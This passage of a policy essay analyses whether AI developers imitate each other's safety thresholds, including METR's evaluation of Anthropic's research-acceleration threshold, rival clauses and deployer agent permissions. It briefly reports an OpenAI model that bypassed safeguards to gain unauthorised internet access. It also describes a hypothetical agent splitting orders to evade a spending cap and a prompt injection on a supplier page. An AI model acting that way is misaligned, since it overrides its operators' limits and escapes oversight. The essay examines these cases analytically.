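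The companies' stated reasons provide little evidence that they copied each other's thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained the April revision as a sharper focus on specific risks, with stronger requirements and clearer guidance. DeepMind's first framework acknowledged that a wider discussion of responsible scaling had informed it, but this doesn't necessarily mean DeepMind took its thresholds from others. Anthropic's current policy still lists "example-setting" among the ways the company tries to influence the industry.

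These documents can neither prove nor rule out herding. If a company's analysis pointed to a threefold acceleration but it published "double" to match a rival, its public text would be the same as that of a company whose analysis pointed to a doubling. To tell the two apart, an outsider would need earlier drafts, internal test results or candid testimony from the people who chose the number. Ideas also spread through conferences, shared advisers and employees who change companies, and a published framework need not mention any of these. Eight versions from three developers are also far too few for a statistical test.

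The sequence counts against the most extreme form of herding, an informational cascade in which every follower adopts the leader's exact choice. Developers have chosen different numbers, and each has revised its own. It is still plausible that they copied each other's categories, phrases and kinds of measure.

### Evaluators who work with several developers

Shared evidence could explain much of the similarity. METR proposed the idea of such frameworks and has since tested or reviewed the work of several companies that adopted them. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and a risk assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release. METR plans to combine assessments of individual companies into a public assessment of the whole industry.

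Its access has grown since then. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time employees, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* listed four organisations working inside OpenAI: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce.

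An evaluator that sees several developers' private results could correct mistakes that none of them would notice alone, but it could also spread its own mistakes. Both effects depend on how much weight the developers give its conclusions.

METR has been willing to criticise a client. In May 2026 it found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR 2026). The report had relied partly on a staff survey about how useful the models were, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it.

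Confidentiality limits what an evaluator can pass on. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked publication of their METR review or removed any part of it, but did neither. For METR's later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers progress faster.

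This is a sensible reason for secrecy, but the secrecy prevents other developers from seeing Anthropic's private signals. They can read METR's conclusions but can't judge how strong the evidence was, which is the condition in which cascades form. METR could apply what it learned at one company when advising another, but only within the limits of its confidentiality agreements.

Shared evaluators also can't explain similarities in areas they didn't examine. According to the forum post on OpenAI's research threshold, self-improvement was the only hazard in the GPT-5.5 report for which OpenAI listed no outside evaluators.

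### How Anthropic decided it had met its threshold

Anthropic and an evaluator applied the same definition of Anthropic's automated research threshold to much of the same data, a comparison outsiders rarely get to see. The two had trouble agreeing on whether the company had met the threshold, even though its definition was the most exact of the three.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this conclusion than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A test saturates when models score too highly for it to measure further improvement.

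On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of Anthropic's report. The public version gave it as "less than a factor of 2", which was accurate but left readers unable to tell whether it meant 1.2 or 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

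Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time and had to describe its risks to investors. In early November it told them that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it announced in an amended filing that the company had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner notes that the two statements are consistent, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole.

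The policy allows this, since either an observed or an expected doubling meets the threshold. Anthropic would observe a doubling late, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has finished. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. If a company progressing at twice the normal rate takes six months to notice, it will have made a year's worth of normal progress before the threshold takes effect.

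METR's main estimate for October shows how much depends on the method. It used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Method | Estimated rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
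| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval includes values above and below two, so the data don't show whether Anthropic had doubled its rate. The figure was lower with all developers' models. METR suggested that earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

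The same figures would lead to different conclusions under other companies' thresholds. Every estimate is far below OpenAI's fivefold acceleration, so OpenAI could confidently say that this part of its Critical threshold had not been met. DeepMind's "substantially" could cover the estimate of 1.9 and perhaps the one of 1.4. A threshold set far above current capabilities is easy to apply for now, but only because it doesn't yet require the developer to do anything. Measurement becomes difficult as models approach a threshold, which is when a developer has the most reason to look at what others have concluded.

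The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with a period in which AI contributed little to research. METR's baseline period runs to October 2025, when researchers were already using AI. If AI had made progress 10% faster by then, an acceleration of 1.9 times on METR's baseline would be 2.1 times on the policy's.

Anthropic also had to decide how much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from additional staff and computing power. METR roughly guessed that about 80% came from AI. By simple proportion, AI would then account for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so AI alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast. That would not meet a threshold requiring AI alone to double the rate of progress, but Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It also requires that the trend seem likely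 to lead to still greater acceleration, and METR found no bottleneck that would prevent this, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She also showed why surveys and productivity figures are poor substitutes for measuring progress. Progress depends not only on researchers' work but also on the computing power they need to test their ideas. If the two matter equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress without more computing power requires nine times as much work. Cotra estimated that doubling overall progress would by now require researchers to work about ten times as fast, though she considered this very uncertain.

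Staff at Anthropic informally estimated their own acceleration at about 12 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Depending on the measure, Anthropic had become roughly two, eight or 12 times as fast. A developer that copied the word "double" from Anthropic's policy but applied it to its staff's productivity would reach its threshold long before Anthropic did.

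Any errors METR and Anthropic made were not fully independent, because both worked from the same internal data. If the benchmarks had stopped registering progress, both would have underestimated it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned on 20 November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. That difficulty affects every developer that relies on similar tests.

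Anthropic's determination doesn't look like herding, since the company acted on its own forecasts and moved before its rivals, but it could lead them to follow. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on 17 November and rated it High for self-improvement. High is a different threshold from Anthropic's, closer to a capable assistant for each researcher than to a doubling of progress, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on the tests behind the rating. Both facts weaken the case that OpenAI was following Anthropic, though the timing might suggest it.

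It would be stronger evidence of herding if other developers declared similar thresholds met, or redefined them, without new results of their own. They know what Anthropic decided but can't see its forecasts, which Zinner lists among the material the company withheld. Like developer C in the cascade model, they would have to guess how much evidence the decision was based on.

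## What happens when one developer loosens its limits

When one developer loosens a limit, its rivals may follow out of imitation or competitive pressure, and either can start a race to the bottom. Imitators treat the change as a guide to the right limit or as a template for their own policies. A rival under competitive pressure may still think the old limit was right, but it now loses customers, staff or investors by keeping it.

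### How policies refer to rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

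The fourth condition stops developers with the same clause from undercutting one another indefinitely, but it lets them all move close to the loosest. Suppose five developers' safeguards block 99%, 98%, 97%, 95% and 80% of attempts at misuse, and the first four then loosen theirs to 81%. If attackers spread their attempts evenly, the share that succeeds rises from 6.2% to 19.2%. If they all go to the loosest developer, 20% succeed whether or not the other four loosen their safeguards. The third condition should therefore rule out loosening when attackers spread their attempts evenly, but might allow it when they all go to the loosest developer.

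Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says some measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025) had already called security a "collective-action problem". Someone who wants to steal a powerful model can target the developer with the weakest security.

Google also compares itself with rivals when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk of misuse. Google treats this as one of several ordinary considerations, whereas OpenAI treats a rival's weak safeguards as an exception with its own conditions. Google may also accept its security as adequate if it is at least as strong as that of similar models. This comparison could preserve a shared mistake, because developers that all judge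 themselves against one another can pass however weak their security is.

For automated AI research, Google doesn't list rivals' models among the considerations for judging its deployment safeguards. This makes sense, since a careless rival doesn't make Google's own model less likely to deceive or sabotage.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has an appendix on competitors that contains three commitments. "Highly capable" here means past the policy's threshold for automated research.

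| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed to do so |
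| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

All three commitments make Anthropic stricter. None covers a close race with a careless competitor, where the pressure to loosen its limits would be greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but doesn't promise to.

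It is also unclear whether the first two commitments now apply, because they depend on a single model, but Anthropic declared that its research as a whole had met the research threshold. Anthropic expects that, even with a clear definition, it will often know too little about its competitors to tell which situation it is in.

### Whether anyone has used a clause

OpenAI does not appear to have used its clause, and it would have to announce any adjustment. Its best-known decision since then came in August 2026, when it applied the framework's Critical level to Astra and tightened its controls. The framework was still in force, since OpenAI had called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks in May.

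Anthropic worries that one developer might pause while others continue with weak safeguards. In July, it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether Google had relied on a rival's weakness, because comparison with rivals is part of Google's normal assessment.

There is no clear case of one developer formally loosening its safeguards because another had released a dangerous model. This is only weak evidence that rivals have no influence, because a developer can rewrite its policy instead of invoking a clause about rivals, or can keep its rules and conclude that a release adds little risk.

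### How small additions become a large one

A marginal-risk test compares each release with the current level of risk, so danger can grow in small steps even if no developer changes its threshold. Suppose the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI, and four developers in turn each allow a release that adds no more than one percentage point. The annual chance could then reach 5%.

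| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added to the current level | Added to the original 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A's | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Developer B's | 1.9% | 2.7% | 0.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Developer C's | 2.7% | 3.6% | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| Developer D's | 3.6% | 4.5% | 0.9 points | 3.5 points |

All four releases pass, but together they make an attack four and a half times as likely. Nobody has copied a threshold or misjudged a model. If A's model is already available and A won't withdraw it, B is right that holding back its own would lower the chance of an attack by only 0.8 points.

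Only A's release would pass if each were measured against the original 1%. But with that fixed baseline, a fifth developer would fail even if its model added no danger, because the total would already be 3.5 points above the baseline. To limit the total without this problem, someone would have to divide a risk allowance among the developers, which no developer can do alone.

The baseline can also rise without anyone adding a new danger. If attackers learn to get around the safeguards on A's model, the baseline rises and B's test becomes easier to pass. The baseline could fall again if A repaired the safeguards, but none of OpenAI's four conditions requires OpenAI to restore its own safeguards when a rival improves.

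The problem is worse if developers count releases that haven't happened yet. Suppose four developers have nearly identical models ready. Releasing any one of the models would raise the chance of an attack from 1% to 4%, and each additional release would add only 0.1 percentage points. The first developer to release would add three points and fail the test. But if each developer assumes that the others will release anyway, each finds that its own model would add only 0.1 points. All four then release, and the chance rises to 4.3%.

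It therefore matters which rival models a policy counts. OpenAI's clause requires a release, and Google's test for misuse refers to publicly available models. Anthropic's second policy, from October 2024, was broader. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the policy allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards even if a rival without equivalent ones was only "on track to imminently pass" a threshold.

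Anthropic now has to report absolute risk as well as marginal risk, so readers should be able to see something like the last column of the table. If it thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. These rules make it harder to hide growth in the total risk, but they don't set a limit on it.

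### The case against pausing alone

The main defence of such clauses is that a careful developer may make the world less safe by stopping alone. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

This argument depends on how likely the leading developer is to lose its lead by pausing, and on how much less careful its rival is. Suppose a careful developer is in the lead, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it carries on. If it pauses to improve its safeguards and keeps its lead, the chance falls to 5%. If a less careful rival overtakes it, the chance rises to 20%. Pausing is then safer only if the chance of losing the lead is below one in three. If the rival is only slightly less careful, and the chance of catastrophe with it in the lead is 12%, pausing is safer as long as the chance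 of losing the lead is below about 71%.

A short pause by a developer with a long lead is therefore easy to defend, unlike a long pause in a close race. But the argument is open to abuse, because every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and all of them would carry on even though they can't all be right. A developer may also have to loosen its own safeguards to stay ahead, which makes its lead less valuable. If loosening them raised the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 15% in the first example, pausing would be safer unless the chance of losing the lead exceeded two in three.

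In autumn 2026, two leading developers slowed down though no law required it. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model, the long first stage of learning from large amounts of data. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

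Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. This is weak evidence against the idea that any lone slowdown is ruinous. A share price reflects expected profits, not whether a company will keep its technical lead, and investors may have approved of a short delay that they would not have tolerated for a year. Lotz adds that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantages of slowing down.

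### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic had described its safety policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. It removed that language on 24 February 2026. GovAI took the old wording to imply that Anthropic would pause if it could not make its models safe enough, although the commitment had always included an exception.

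Anthropic had widened the exception over time. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version applied if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but using it required Anthropic to press the US government to act. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy without invoking the exception.

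Its main reason was the collective-action problem. It also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, added that the highest level of security, which some readers expected later thresholds to require, was not yet possible.

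Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It moved some stronger ones, including protection against theft by governments, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI points out that this reversed the starting position. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors lacked similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and adds more if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

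If several developers follow the same rule, their initial safeguards matter. Suppose five equally advanced developers follow the old rule and begin with strict safeguards. They stay strict until one loosens, and then the rest may follow. If all five follow the new rule and begin with modest safeguards, they stay modest, even though each would be strict if the other four were. Several would have to become stricter before the new rule had much effect.

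Some critics said they had lost trust in Anthropic because it had let people believe the commitment was more binding than it was. GovAI's analysts also reacted negatively at first, because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic called the risk unacceptable but defended the release would attract less attention.

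They became more favourable after studying the policy. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also valued its new public risk reports and its published list of safety goals, though Anthropic still largely judges its own performance. They argued that if regulation is the only solution to the collective-action problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

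The policy still allows a pause, and the delay Anthropic announced in November shows that dropping the commitment did not end voluntary delays. But outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to a stated condition under which it must stop, except in the situations listed in the appendix.

The February change looks more like a response to competitive pressure than imitation. Anthropic expected that keeping its limits when rivals did not would put it at too great a disadvantage. It did not say that a rival had shown the limits to be too strict. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published similar concerns about a year earlier, but this doesn't show that Anthropic took the idea from them. METR's original 2023 proposal for the frameworks had already suggested exceptions in case rivals were reckless.

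GovAI worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Many had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so they might also copy its loosening. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, required the company to halt development of a model that reached Critical for any tracked hazard until it had specified adequate safeguards. If the rewritten version drops that requirement and cites Anthropic's policy, this would suggest imitation. If it instead cites a competitor's weakly protected model, competitive pressure would be the better explanation.

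### The race to the top

Amodei believes that Anthropic can use competition to make rivals more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and rivals adopt it because recruits, customers or the media reward it. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

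Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many chose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them.

Amodei is an interested party, and he doesn't name the practices or count the cases. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the effect "a cool dynamic" but suspects that it could mislead. Candidates trying to look like a good fit for Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about. Other companies may then overestimate its importance to recruits because, as in a cascade, they would be responding to choices that reveal less than they seem to.

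OpenAI's own framework is firmer evidence that practices spread. OpenAI says in one footnote that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's updated policy, and in another that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which hazards to track. In both cases OpenAI openly imitated procedures or criteria, not the level of any threshold.

In a more recent case, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 12 September that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company would match the promise. By mid-November, OpenAI had named four organisations. A White House accord also called for similar steps, and OpenAI had its own security failures to answer for, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive. But Altman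 expressly offered to match Anthropic's promise, so this case is better documented than the recruits' reports.

Amodei's race to the top relies mostly on competitive pressure, as a race to the bottom does. A company may adopt a practice to stop losing recruits without believing in it. The pressure should work best for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing reports or hosting an evaluator on site. A recruit can't easily tell whether a threshold for biological weapons is at the right level, so a company gains less by correcting it.

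Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' practices, but that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the improvement doesn't justify the faster race, especially since Amodei concedes that a company can lead by example without being ahead. Someone who thinks good practices can make the risks very small, as Amodei does, would judge the trade-off differently.

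### A waiting period of 14 days or 90

Amodei's essay of 30 November proposes a new limit that rivals could adopt or ignore. His proposals for legislation include a waiting period before a developer could use a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. According to BNN Bloomberg, he recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14. It will apply the 14-day period as an experiment to each model that "advances the frontier".

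The waiting period is meant to prevent models from building better versions of themselves so fast that people lose control. Even if a model could design and train its successor overnight, a 14-day wait would limit a chain of such models to about 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait to about six, and a 90-day wait to about four.

The immediate effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep using older models while they wait. If a new model would double the speed of research, each day of waiting sets research back by half a day. Anthropic would lose about a week per model under its own rule, compared with 30 to 45 days under the rule Amodei wants for everyone.

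BNN Bloomberg attributes the gap to competitive pressure and investors' demands. This is plausible because a wait hurts a company more when its rivals don't have to observe it. The explanation also fits the February policy, in which Anthropic promises less on its own than it recommends for the industry. But Amodei says that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and that Anthropic may lengthen it. Even without competitors, a company might reasonably begin with a short trial of an untested rule.

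Later the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz describes these as limits that would change over time, alongside shared safety standards. OpenAI was therefore proposing a cap on capability, whereas Anthropic had adopted a waiting period that limits speed, and a developer could meet either limit without meeting the other.

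Given the timing, OpenAI probably didn't write its essay as a considered reply to the 14-day rule. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* had described Altman taking employees through three proposals discussed in the industry, and stressed how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree. The two companies seem to have drawn on the same debate and preferred different limits, which is evidence against simple imitation. OpenAI does not appear to have adopted a waiting period, but after only a few days it is too early to tell whether it will.

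If rivals do adopt a waiting period, its length would suggest why. A rival persuaded by Amodei's argument has reason to consider 60 to 90 days, at least once others do the same. A rival that chose exactly 14 days would more likely be following Anthropic's example. If several did, the compromise could become an industry standard, and later companies might mistake it for Anthropic's judgement of how long a safe wait should be.

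## How deployers set limits on AI agents

Companies that deploy AI agents have to decide whether an agent may pay a bill or delete a file without approval, but rarely whether a model is too dangerous to release. A badly set permission usually does far less harm than a badly set threshold for automated AI research, but many more organisations can set permissions badly, and they often start from the same settings.

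### The limits on one purchase

Suppose a company uses an agent to replace broken laptops. An employee reports a fault, and the agent compares suppliers, fills a basket and pays. The company might set these limits:

| Limit | Example | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The agent can read the equipment list and three suppliers' sites, but not payroll or staff email | Throughout |
| Unattended time | After 30 minutes without finishing, the agent stops and reports | While it compares suppliers |
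| Spending | $2,000 per order and $10,000 per month | When it fills the basket and pays |
| Approval | The office manager confirms the order | Just before payment |
| Stopping | The office manager or the IT desk can halt the agent and block its card | At any time |

If the agent orders ten laptops instead of one, the $2,000 cap on each order blocks the purchase. But suppose the company has dropped the approval step, and a fault makes the agent repeat a $1,800 order every ten minutes for twelve hours. Each order is under the cap, so the agent would spend $129,600 unless a monthly cap stopped it, which would happen after five orders and $9,000.

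Neither cap helps if hidden text on a supplier's web page instructs the agent to ship the laptop to a stranger, because the price is still right. The office manager might notice the wrong address, or the company could restrict deliveries to addresses it has already saved.

A deployer might let an agent edit a copy of the code and run tests for an hour, but require a programmer's approval before the change goes live. A permission that works well for code can be too loose for purchases, because programmers can usually undo a bad edit but a company may never recover a payment.

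### What the products allow

A company's choice of limits depends partly on the product it buys. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and grades their autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches.

| Type of product | Number | Typical autonomy | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
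| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1–3 | Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | Some ask only before risky steps, such as logging in or paying |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1–2 during design, often 3–5 in use | Largely up to the company that builds the agent |

Whether the laptop order needed approval would have depended on the product. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval at checkout, while Perplexity's browser, Comet, continued without asking once it had the task. A company that moved its instructions from ChatGPT Agent to Comet could have lost the approval step without deciding to drop it.

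Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. Four others could act on their own but had no documented stop control: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, a company could only stop all its agents at once or withdraw them from service. An employee who suspects a problem with one agent's purchase may hesitate to stop them all if that also shuts down customer support. The Index relies on public documents, not tests, so some of these products may have undocumented controls.

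A stop control also depends on how the model responds to it. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, requires Microsoft's models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Suppose a company caps each order at $2,000, and no suitable laptop and charger together cost less than that. An agent trained mainly to finish its tasks might buy them in two separate orders. Under Microsoft's draft, it should report that it couldn't complete the purchase, so the company would soon find out if it had set the cap too low.

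The draft doesn't yet affect many deployers. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, reported that Microsoft was consulting the public for six weeks and planned to revise the draft towards the end of the year, to guide its model development from 2027. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the code covers only Microsoft's own models. It therefore gives no assurance to a company that runs another developer's model on Microsoft's cloud.

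### How much approval people require

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%.

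Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

Part of the difference may come from who the experienced users are. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and these users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic adds that they may take on harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

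Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people grant 93% of approval requests, but this doesn't show whether they read them. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer might refuse all 50, plus 20 harmless ones. A careless reviewer who refuses 70 at random would catch only three or four of the harmful ones. Both reviewers approve 93% of the requests, but a deployer could tell them apart by planting harmful requests and counting how many each refuses.

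The median unattended turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth across model releases, so better models probably don't fully explain it. Users may also have become more willing to let the agent run. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as many new users joined.

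Anthropic also analysed 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 80% came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, so requiring approval only for irreversible actions would have interrupted the agents about once every 125 actions.

People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. But Anthropic couldn't see any checks that customers made later.

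Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the argument is reasonable for software, which people can test before release and which accounted for nearly half of the actions. It is weaker for payments, because someone who is only watching may not react until the money has gone.

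### How deployers arrive at the same limit

Deployers can most easily end up with the same limit by keeping the vendor's default. HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build workflow agents, requires approval for actions unless the company changes the setting. Even under the default, agents that start automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without approval.

Companies may also copy templates. Breeze users fill in the fields of a ready-made template instead of writing code. This saves work, but a template can contain permissions as well as instructions. If a furniture shop writes a template that allows refunds of up to $200, a bookshop that reuses it may never ask where that limit came from.

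Contracts can impose similar rules on many deployers. Microsoft requires all customers of its AI services to follow one code of conduct. In a 2024 version of its *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft told customers to "implement meaningful human oversight" as appropriate to the application. Wording like this makes deployers' policies look alike but lets each company choose its own limits.

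Buyers can also insist on certificates. All but five of the agents in the Index had at least one documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Those two mainly concern information security, so they don't limit how much an agent may spend. But an insurer could, for example, refuse to cover unapproved payments above $1,000. Its customers would then have reason to choose the same limit without knowing what the others had done.

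Finally, deployers may imitate their peers, for example to gain legal cover. But neither Anthropic's study nor the Index shows whether deployers copy one another or set similar limits for other reasons. Anthropic's data on how users change with experience come from one product, and the Index records what vendors offered, not what their customers chose.

A vendor could measure the effect of defaults by giving half of its new customers a default spending limit of $500 and the other half $1,000. If 60% of the first group and 15% of the second had a $500 limit three months later, the default would account for the difference of 45 percentage points. To test for imitation, the vendor could leave the field blank for everyone but show half of the customers the most common limit among similar companies. If the limits in that half clustered more closely around the one shown, those customers would be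 following their peers. If they also gave less weight to their own agents' errors when choosing a limit, that would be evidence of herding.

To identify imitation without an experiment, researchers would need a dated record of each company's settings, along with the dates of contract renewals, incidents, and changes to defaults and templates. If a company changed its limit soon after a competitor announced one, and none of those other events had happened, imitation would be a likely explanation. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* already combines Claude Code's activity records with productivity data from GitHub. Researchers could add approval settings and contract dates to similar data.

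### One default, thousands of deployers

Suppose 10,000 companies use the same platform. If each set its own spending limit and had a 20% chance of making it too loose, about 2,000 would have a loose limit. Now suppose the vendor supplies a default that has a 10% chance of being too loose, and 70% of companies keep it. If the default is tight enough, about 600 companies have a loose limit, because 20% of the 3,000 that chose their own made it too loose. If the default is too loose, the total rises to about 7,600. The default reduces the average number of loose limits from 2,000 to 1,300, but it also creates a 10% chance that most companies have a loose limit at the same time.

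The vendor is also better placed to notice the mistake. If a loose limit causes a serious wrong payment at each company once every 1,000 weeks on average, a single company would wait about 19 years to see one. The 7,000 companies that kept the default would together have about seven in the first week. The vendor can see the pattern if its customers report these payments or it monitors the agents itself.

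The vendor can then correct the limit quickly, especially in a hosted service, where it runs the software for its customers. One update could tighten the limit at all 7,000 companies. But if the vendor changes the default only for new customers, to avoid disrupting existing ones, the old mistake remains. Companies that have already copied a template may also never receive a correction to it. Similarly, the chemical limits that OSHA had copied from the ACGIH's list into law stayed in force after the ACGIH revised the list.

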